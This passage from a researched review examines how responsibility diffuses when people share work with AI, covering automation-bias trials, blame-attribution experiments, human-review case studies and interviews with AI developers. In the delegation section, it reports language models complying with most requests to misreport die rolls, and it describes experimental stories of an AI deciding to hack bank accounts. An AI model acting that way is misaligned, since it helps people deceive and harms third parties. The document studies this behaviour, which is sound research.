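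A deployer could make things worse by relying on the human check when it chooses a robot. Suppose it can tolerate 2% of defects getting through. If it expects inspectors to be as careful as they are when working alone, it might buy a cheap robot that misses 13%. If the inspectors then miss 34% of the defects the robot misses, 4.4% would get through, more than twice the target. The real figure might be somewhat lower, since people may search harder when they have often seen the robot fail.

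These estimates are as uncertain as the experiment they come from. If we treat the result for students who worked alone as fixed, the rough interval given above would put the pair's misses between 0.9% and 2.7%. At the low end, sharing the task with a robot would make little difference.

The calculation also benefits from the researchers having chosen the robot's errors. The cases a real system gets wrong are often likely to be hard for people too. Suppose the clinician at the eye clinic finds 80% of disease overall but only half of it in dim photographs, and nearly all the tool's misses are in dim photographs. She will then catch about half of those misses, even if she works as carefully as she would alone. Someone who expected her to catch 80% might conclude that she had been relying on the tool. So a disappointing result from a human check is not by itself evidence of diffused responsibility.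 Researchers have to compare it with how well the same person, or a similar one, judges the same difficult cases without the machine.

### Giving vague orders

People can also share a task with a machine by instructing it and leaving the details to it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this makes cheating easier. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two paid an extra four cents. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others used one of three interfaces to instruct a machine to report for them.

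| Method | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each number | 95% |
| Rules for the machine | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Which of three sets of examples the machine should learn from: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Goal dial | A setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

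In a second study of 801 people, those offered an interface could instead report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money as someone who writes a rule to report six whenever the die shows one, but doesn't have to spell out the lie. This is a form of diffused responsibility, because the person leaves to the machine the part of the decision that would have felt wrong.

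The interfaces differ in other ways too. A person who reports a roll has just seen the right answer, whereas someone facing a dial with seven settings might choose one near the middle without thinking of it as a lie. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. They had not expected the drop to 75% with explicit rules, because people who write such rules can't be vague about what they want.

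In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as requests for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. So the vagueness of an interface seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine or a person.

The agents' behaviour differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 other people, who earned money for following them. When the instructions asked for full cheating, many of these people refused and reported honestly. Of four language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than any other safeguard,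 but usually did not eliminate it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well behave differently. But a human subordinate who might refuse is an extra check on the person giving orders, and an organisation that replaces the subordinate with any compliant machine loses that check, perhaps without realising it had one.

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied whether people experience a computer's actions as their own. Part of their method relies on people's tendency to perceive the gap between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it was, which psychologists use as an indirect measure of the feeling of being in control.

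In the second of two experiments, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character in a simple game moved that way to win or lose points. The 47 people included in the analysis perceived the gap between the key press and the voice as shorter than it was, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they felt in control of the computer's immediate response but not of the final result. The first experiment, with 35 people and a less meaningful task, also found no sense of control over the final result.

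Participants answered differently when the researchers asked them directly how much they had caused the movement. They said it was mostly their doing when they had chosen the direction, and mostly not when they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random. Both answers were reasonable, which suggests that people can judge their part in an outcome fairly well even without an immediate feeling of having caused it.

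The results fit with those of Köbis and colleagues, in that people treat an outcome as less their own when they specify less of it. But misjudging an interval by a few hundredths of a second is very different from neglecting a safety check, and Didion and colleagues did not test whether people with a weaker feeling of control take less care. An earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues adapted, also found that the feeling of control over the final result was missing when one person prompted another to act, so the effect is not specific to computers.

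### Who people blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This is the opposite of what one might expect if working with AI let people escape responsibility. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The employee's teammate was either an AI system or another employee, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more for the employee.

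In four studies (of 302, 602, 296 and 601 people), the employee received 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a human. The highest figure may be 13, because the paper gives two values for one of the averages. The shift was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial records. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although this gave them a reason to blame the teammate.

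The averages hide much disagreement. In the first study, participants gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate, slightly below the midpoint, and 41 with a human one. Their answers varied much more with the AI teammate. People roughly agreed on how to split blame between two humans, but when one teammate was an AI, some put nearly all the blame on either the human or the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI system as less free to choose what it did, and in the second study this perception statistically accounted for 5 points of the average 12-point rise in blame. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not try to change them, so something else might explain both the perceptions and the blame. They found no support for the alternative explanations that working with AI threatens people's self-worth or that people blame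 the human because the AI seems to lack a mind.

The researchers treat an even split as the correct answer because the story gives no reason to favour either teammate, but this is debatable. If an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility, as Porter and colleagues hold, then all of it belongs to humans, and the difficulty is to say which ones. The scale did not include the bank, which chose to use the system, or the firm that developed it, so participants who thought that a person must answer for the mistake had only one person to choose.

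In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants stories in which someone hacks bank accounts, and varied who set the goal and who chose the means. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers later added the developer.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
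| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 25 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose to do something illegal, whether human or AI, but they blamed humans more. A human who decided to hack received 94 points, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same decision. When one party gave the order and the other carried it out, the human received more blame in either role.

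The AI system often receives more blame than the user in this study, which is consistent with the bank-loan experiments because they made a different comparison. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who has an AI teammate with one who has a human teammate, while Carro and Lagnado compared the user with the AI system. A person can be blamed more for working with an AI system than with a colleague and still be blamed less than the AI system, as happened in the first bank-loan study. Carro and Lagnado's stories also stated who had made the harmful choice, whereas the bank-loan stories left it open. People may default to blaming the human mainly when they don't know what happened.

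Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, particularly when the AI system had chosen to hack, even though the user had also left the system unsupervised in that case. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In one version of the scenario, the developer learned from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, despite its distance from the theft.

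Dividing the AI system into parts had a similar effect. When the story described a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give every party the maximum rating, so they didn't have to blame the user less in order to blame another party more. The drop may partly reflect differences between the two samples, which Carro and Lagnado recruited separately, and the later sample was about eight years older on average. If the effect is real, a firm could change how much blame its customers receive by describing its product as one system or as several.

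### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a position in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The idea overlaps with the "liability sink" that Ryan and colleagues describe, but Elish's term emphasises that the failure looks like the operator's mistake afterwards, because the operator was there and had a hand on the controls.

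The experiments on blame partly support the idea of a moral crumple zone. Participants shifted responsibility towards a human with an AI teammate, without any evidence that this human had done anything wrong. But a moral crumple zone also requires that the person had little control, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary how much control the employee had. An employee who could have overruled the AI system but did not may deserve the additional blame.

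Carro and Lagnado did vary control, and their participants blamed users more when they had more of it. A user who ordered a hack received 87 points of blame, and one who only asked for money received 50. This is consistent with fair judgment, although 50 points is a lot for an innocent request. The drop in blame once the developer was introduced suggests that blame depends heavily on what people know about the other parties. An accident report that mentions only an operator and a machine may therefore create a crumple zone even if nobody intends to protect the developer.

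Both sets of experiments used short invented stories, which let researchers change one detail at a time but left out much of what decides blame in practice. Accepting 48 points of responsibility on a slider has no consequences for a participant, whereas an employee facing dismissal has a strong reason to blame the vendor, and the vendor has lawyers who can shift the blame back. Participants also received an agreed set of facts, but after a real failure the parties may dispute what the system did and who knew about it. The stories concerned bank loans and hacked accounts, and the participants came from a few English-speaking countries.

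### Feeling responsible and checking less

People can feel responsible for work they share with a machine and still check it less well. The students who searched circuit boards with the robot said that they felt responsible for the task, but they missed about twice as many of the critical defects as those who worked alone. One explanation is that a person can sincerely judge, before or after the work, that they should answer for the result, yet not be paying attention during the second or two when a hairline crack is in view.

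People are also poor at noticing their own lapses. Darley and Latané's students believed the other listeners had not affected them, and the students with the robot thought they had searched just as hard as anyone. Someone who believes she is already being careful has no reason to change, so if a deployer asks her to sign a statement accepting responsibility for each result, she may sign it in good faith and carry on as before.

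Sharing a task with a machine can also give a person less reason to be careful, even if she expects more blame for each failure. Over the circuit-board session, an inspector who stopped searching would let through 96 defects if she worked alone, but only 5 if she checked the boards after the robot. Suppose she also expects 17% more blame for each missed defect because her partner is a machine, which is the proportional increase in the first bank-loan study. Her total expected blame for not searching would still be about 94% lower than if she worked alone. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two unrelated experiments, and the result would be different if a single serious miss could end her career.

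None of these experiments measured blame and checking in the same people. Cymek and colleagues did not punish students for missing defects, and the participants in the blame studies had nothing to check. The results therefore cannot show whether the students working with the robot would have been more attentive if they had expected to be blamed. Experiments that make people justify their decisions address that question more directly. The results above also concern individuals, whereas a firm that relies on another firm's tests has managers, budgets and contracts.

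With a signature on every report, the eye clinic would know whom to question about a missed diagnosis, but not how many of the tool's errors the clinician catches. To measure this, the clinic could add photographs of patients with known disease to her queue, mark them "no action" as the tool might, and count how many she finds.

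## Trials and field studies of human review of AI output

When it is unclear who should answer for an AI system's mistakes, the usual remedy is a human in the loop, who must review or approve each output before it takes effect. EU law, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The remedy is popular because it requires no change to the model and no agreement among the firms in the supply chain, gives the check to someone who can see the particular case, and records who was responsible for it. Having a named reviewer doesn't ensure that errors are caught, but researchers have now run enough trials with professionals to give a fair idea of how many errors reviewers catch.

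### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer prevents harm by noticing an error and then overruling it. If the clinician at the eye clinic notices 60% of the errors the tool makes and overrules half of those, her review removes 30% of the tool's errors.

A human reviewer needs time, information and competence to notice errors. Time is often short. Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, said that the people who oversee Google's automated bans on Gmail accounts work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Information matters because people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The same review reports that non-specialists and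 junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often than experts do.

The clinician also needs to see errors often enough to stay attentive. Radiologists in breast screening already read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If the eye tool were wrong once in a thousand photographs and the clinician checked forty an hour, she would see one error every 25 hours. A more accurate tool therefore makes patients safer but makes the reviewer's job harder to do well. This may be what happened to the students who searched circuit boards after a robot had searched them.

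Overruling an error takes authority. It has to be authority that she can use without ruining her career or falling hopelessly behind.

Automation bias mainly affects what people notice. It leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A clinician examining a patient's eye with an AI tool makes an error of commission if she refers the patient because the tool recommends it, although she can see that the eye is healthy. If she misses a lesion because the tool did not flag it, that is an error of omission. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a system less closely because it usually works.

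These are failures of attention or judgement, and they can occur even when the reviewer knows that the check is her job. In a failure of responsibility, nobody does the check because it isn't clearly anyone's duty, or because the person responsible cannot safely do it. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, even though both let the same wrong output through.

### Doctors given wrong advice

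Much of the concern about automation bias in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops are alarming, but they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, not accuracy without any suggestions. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is also higher than any hospital would knowingly accept in a tool it bought.

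*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger early study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed cases of acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points compared with unaided work, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. The physicians given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic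 Reasoning*, lists diffusion of responsibility as a possible mechanism. But both groups had the same duty and differed only in the quality of the advice, so the result cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice felt less responsible or were just misled.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these studies for judging a human check. The researchers asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI tool's answer with its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because each physician answered before seeing the tool's answer, readers can use the paper's counts to work out what happened to each of the 736 decisions.

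| | Physician's first answer right | Physician's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 473 decisions, of which physicians changed 6 to a wrong answer | 171 decisions, of which physicians changed 110 to the right answer |
| Tool wrong | 48 decisions, of which physicians changed 17 to a wrong answer | 44 decisions, of which physicians corrected none |

The tool was wrong 92 times. The physicians' final answers avoided 31 of those errors, and in every such case the physician had known the right answer before seeing the tool's advice. The physicians also gave a wrong final answer 67 times when the tool was right, mostly because they kept their own initial mistake. They were considerably more accurate with the tool's advice than without it, but on average less accurate than the tool alone, which would have scored 87.5%.

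Reviewers are meant to catch errors that come with a plausible source, but the physicians were worse at resisting these. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the tool's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so physicians may have judged the citations more generously when they were already unsure.

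Some groups are easier to mislead than others. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on images of skin disease. When the AI explained its answer in fluent language, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The comparison between the groups is loose because laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the possible diagnoses.

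Experiments with trainees also suggest that expertise protects people:

- In a radiography study, AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points when it was correct and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong, as *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports. Among students the drop was 9.6 points.
- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made them less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.
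- In a simulation of remote patient monitoring, nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. The scale measures how well they told emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% would mean that they worried more about the wrong patients. The "nurses" were 450 nursing students and only 12 licensed nurses, as AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* makes clear.

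In most of these studies, the researchers chose the errors or made them much more common than a deployer would accept. This is a sensible way to measure how people respond to an error, but a poor guide to how often patients would be harmed. The results could overstate harm because errors were more common than in practice, or understate it because frequent errors may make reviewers more alert.

### Reviewers rarely beat the better partner

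The finding that physicians and a tool together did worse than the tool alone is consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the human was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

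Later medical trials have mostly followed this pattern, though with better models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's opinion came either before or after the physician's. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

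Reviewers can be useful even when they lower a system's average accuracy. A reviewer who makes ten harmless mistakes but stops one fatal error has lowered the system's score and saved a life. People and machines also fail on different cases. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when a patient had atypical symptoms or the image contained something unrelated. A deployer could therefore send unusual cases to people instead of asking them to second-guess everything. The trials do undermine the habit of treating a human signature as proof that somebody has dealt with the model's errors.

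### When the duty is already clear

In all these trials, participants knew that they alone were responsible for the answer. They still accepted wrong advice, so automation bias does not depend on confusion about duties. Some participants may have assumed that somebody had vetted the tool, which would be a mild form of diffusion, but the published results do not distinguish that assumption from ordinary trust in advice that is usually good.

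Changing how the advice is presented can help without changing anyone's duties. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

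Three other language models produced the traffic light, so this was partly a second automated check with a person acting on the result. It would be less effective against an error that all the models shared. Another option, which Xu and colleagues' results support, is to ask reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This takes longer, and a clinic that bought the tool to see more patients may not want to do it.

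Neither the physicians nor the students with the circuit boards faced consequences for a miss, so these results do not rule out an effect of accountability on attention. A physician who expected a panel to question her might check more carefully, but she might also become more reluctant to depart from the machine's advice, as seems to have happened to some doctors in the United States.

### Free to overrule, afraid to do it

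NarxCare, a tool built on a national database of prescriptions, gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses the tool. The company that provides it says that the score should inform decisions and not automate them, so in principle clinicians are free to disagree with it.

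Many states require clinicians to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search the data without a warrant to build cases against doctors and patients. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score may have to defend herself to people who can take away her licence, but she is unlikely to hear from a patient who spends the next month in pain because she refused. Hoffmann reports that prescribers have come to rely heavily on the scores, and that patients with legitimate needs, including people with chronic pain, have had trouble getting their medication.

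This is nearly the reverse of diffused responsibility. The doctor knows that the decision is hers and may well notice that a score looks wrong, but she expects to be held responsible for only one of the two possible mistakes. A rule protecting reasoned departures from the score might help her, and so might routine scrutiny of refusals, but more training in automation bias would not.

This kind of harm is also easy to overlook. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescribing can look safe in crude statistics when it means patients are not getting care they need. Hoffmann's account doesn't include how many patients this happened to, or how much the threat of prosecution would have reduced prescribing without any score.

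### Two reviewers who had to agree

A British case had more human review than most. Immigrants to the UK have to show they can speak English, and one way was to pass a test run by ETS, an international testing organisation. ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings, a sign that someone had sat the test for other people. If the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

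Hoffmann writes that over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. The reviewers classified more than half of these as invalid and the rest as questionable, apparently clearing none. ETS sent the list of invalid tests to the government, which cancelled visas and began deportations.

Requiring two reviewers to agree should protect honest candidates only if each reviewer judges the case independently. Suppose that one reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of the software's flags on honest candidates. Two independent reviewers would both confirm such a flag 4% of the time. If the flag sways both reviewers in the same cases, the figure stays near 20%, and the second review makes the process look more careful while protecting few additional candidates.

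Hoffmann infers that the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias and by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. She notes that it is unclear whether they were experts or had any training in comparing voices. If they had neither expertise nor training, they may have had no real basis for an opinion. One also can't tell from the figures how many of the accused had cheated.

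There was a second failure, which closer attention to individual recordings would not have fixed. Anyone who looked at the total would have seen that the software was flagging almost everybody, but Hoffmann says that clearly nobody checked. A reviewer comparing two voices does not see the overall flag rate. ETS could have calculated it, and the government could have asked for it before acting on the list. Whether each left the job to the other or neither thought of it, someone with the duty to examine the totals and the power to stop the process could have prevented a great deal of harm by calculating that rate.

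### Where shared review has worked

The best evidence for sharing work with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, which implies that roughly nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader.

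| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The result of this trial counts against the claim that working alongside a machine always makes people careless enough to cancel its benefits. The difference in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial rules out a rate more than about 18% higher with AI.

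The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet only 11 fewer cancers came to light between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have stayed hidden until the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Automation bias may also have been present, with radiologists missing some cancers because the AI had not marked them but finding many more because it had marked others. The trial measured the net effect of giving specialists a defined task, fewer images to read and a score showing where to concentrate, so its results do not show which of these improved detection.

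A second encouraging result comes from software, where a colleague traditionally reviews each proposed change before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted (undid) did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

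Over the same period, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many changes went in without human review. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

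The lost reviews may have had little value, or the damage may not have appeared yet, because reverts only capture faults that somebody noticed soon enough to undo. He and colleagues report no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out that losing the reviews led to undetected defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain.

A shortage of time explains much of this pattern, which could otherwise look like diffusion of responsibility, with people relying on the automated reviewer. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written with AI were just as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments, so reviewers were not neglecting AI-written work in particular. They had too much to review overall, after the company set a target for output and, as far as the study reports, none for review.

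*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes made without AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on changes made without AI. Because comments fell on both, AI use in writing the code cannot be the whole cause. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes a person made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

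Some evidence from routine care suggests that doctors do not simply copy what an AI system tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. When the researchers tried to identify those consultations from the doctors' notes, they did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence about whether the occasional wrong suggestion misleads doctors, because that could happen in one case out of fifty without leaving a visible pattern in the notes.

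### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that they cannot. If so, requiring oversight not only fails but also reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

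Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

Both of Hoffmann's cases lend him some support. NarxCare's provider can say that the clinician always had the final decision. In the English-test case, the two reviewers may have made the accusations look sound enough to act on. Ministers would probably not have deported people based on software alone when it flagged 97% of candidates, though this is a guess. The case can also be read as evidence against him, because the reviewers declined to confirm a large minority of the flags. If the government had acted on the software alone, more people would have been on the list.

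The trials since 2021 also suggest that Green's first premise is too strong if it means that people cannot oversee AI at all. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the tool contradicted it, and physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were hardly misled. The trials do support a weaker reading of the premise, that nobody should assume a reviewer will catch most errors.

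The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), treats overseers as fallible people who may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes principles for designing institutions that allow for this, as democracies do with officials. Laux and Green both want somebody to check the overseers. They differ mainly over whether requiring human oversight is a useful starting point or a distraction from the decision to use the algorithm in the first place.

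The Swedish trial is roughly what passing Green's test would look like. Researchers compared people and software together with the existing service before recommending the change, and they measured missed cancers as well as workload. Few deployers could do the same. Enrolment began in 2021 and the final results came out in 2026, by which time a hospital would have had newer software to choose from. A deployer can run a more modest test, such as planting known errors, as the eye clinic could, and publish the result. An agency that refused even that would lend some support to Green's suspicion, because it would be relying on a safeguard that it was unwilling to test.

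## Interviews and organisational studies of how AI firms divide responsibility

Human reviewers depend on what other people have built, tested and chosen to tell them. Researchers have studied how those people divide their duties mostly by interviewing them. The interviews are good evidence of what engineers think their job includes, which accident reports and performance tests seldom record. But the researchers did not compare failures between teams that divided their duties differently, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often a narrow view of the job leads to harm.

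### Someone else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in start-ups, multinationals, universities and open-source projects. Employers increasingly ask such people to fill in checklists about the harm their systems might do. The participants agreed that AI could do harm, but they often thought that dealing with it was beyond their power, competence or role. They usually assigned the responsibility to whoever came before or after their team in the supply chain.

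Their reasons varied with their position in the chain. A researcher who had devised a general method for improving models saw nothing to worry about beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another comparison from this end of the chain was to a company that makes pipe-making equipment, which its customer then uses to make gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because his audience cared about speed and accuracy figures and the next engineer would know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

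A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users instead of him, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He also distrusted Facebook, although his product depended on its headset and platform.

Widder and Nafus write that the translation engineer's remarks felt like statements of fact rather than excuses. If he was sincere, telling him he has a duty might change what he does, which is less likely with someone knowingly shifting blame. But even a sincere belief can be wrong, and he could have tested the translations for bias or chosen a different framework.

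Some participants gave more mundane reasons. One had no working hours set aside for responsible AI. A researcher who spent his days talking to customers said filling in the ethics assessment was not his role, although he suspected he would do it better than the engineers who did. Another team had a contractor write its first model card, a document that describes a model's data, intended uses and limits. In the last two cases the duty was clear enough, but it went to people badly placed to carry it out.

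### How a hazard falls between modules

Programmers have built large systems out of modules since the 1970s. A module is a self-contained part that other teams can use without knowing how it works inside. This lets hundreds of people work on one product, but it can also leave a hazard without an owner, in four steps:

1. A firm divides the product into modules and specifies what each should take in and put out.
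2. Each team tests its own module against that specification.
3. The next team treats the module as a finished part and tests only what it adds.
4. A harm that arises from two modules together appears in neither specification, so neither team looks for it.

Suppose the eye clinic's vendor buys a program from another firm to sharpen photographs before the model processes them. The other firm checks that people find the sharpened pictures clearer, the model firm checks its model on ordinary photographs, and both products pass. But the sharpening program removes faint specks as if they were dust, including small bleeds in the retina. Someone would have to test the model on sharpened photographs of patients with known disease to discover the problem, and nobody's specification includes that test.

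Testing the whole system is also technically harder than testing its parts. Cobbe and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold for the combined system, and that different firms may have tested against different threats. If three components each work 98% of the time and fail independently, the chain works about 94% of the time. But if one component gives the next one inputs unlike any it was tested on, the second component's 98% figure no longer applies.

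For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained, and 14 of them described testing for failures. The quality of the testing varied widely. Some asked the model a few random questions, while others combined automated measures with human judgement. The interviews seem to fit better with the view that no one has a settled duty to test the combination of model and software thoroughly than with the view that no one tests it.

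A student in Widder and Nafus's study had a problem similar to the clinic's dim photographs. He was building software to detect cancer in X-rays, but he had never seen the machine that took them and did not know how the amount of light affected the images. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation of the data would have helped much, because he lacked the background to interpret it.

Several participants acted on concerns beyond their own module. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face) into face recognition (identifying whose face it is). A client asked another participant's team for "object tracking". She watched the client's videos and saw garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until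 the client went elsewhere. Her formal duties had not changed, but she had looked at the data, which possibly nobody else at the firm had done.

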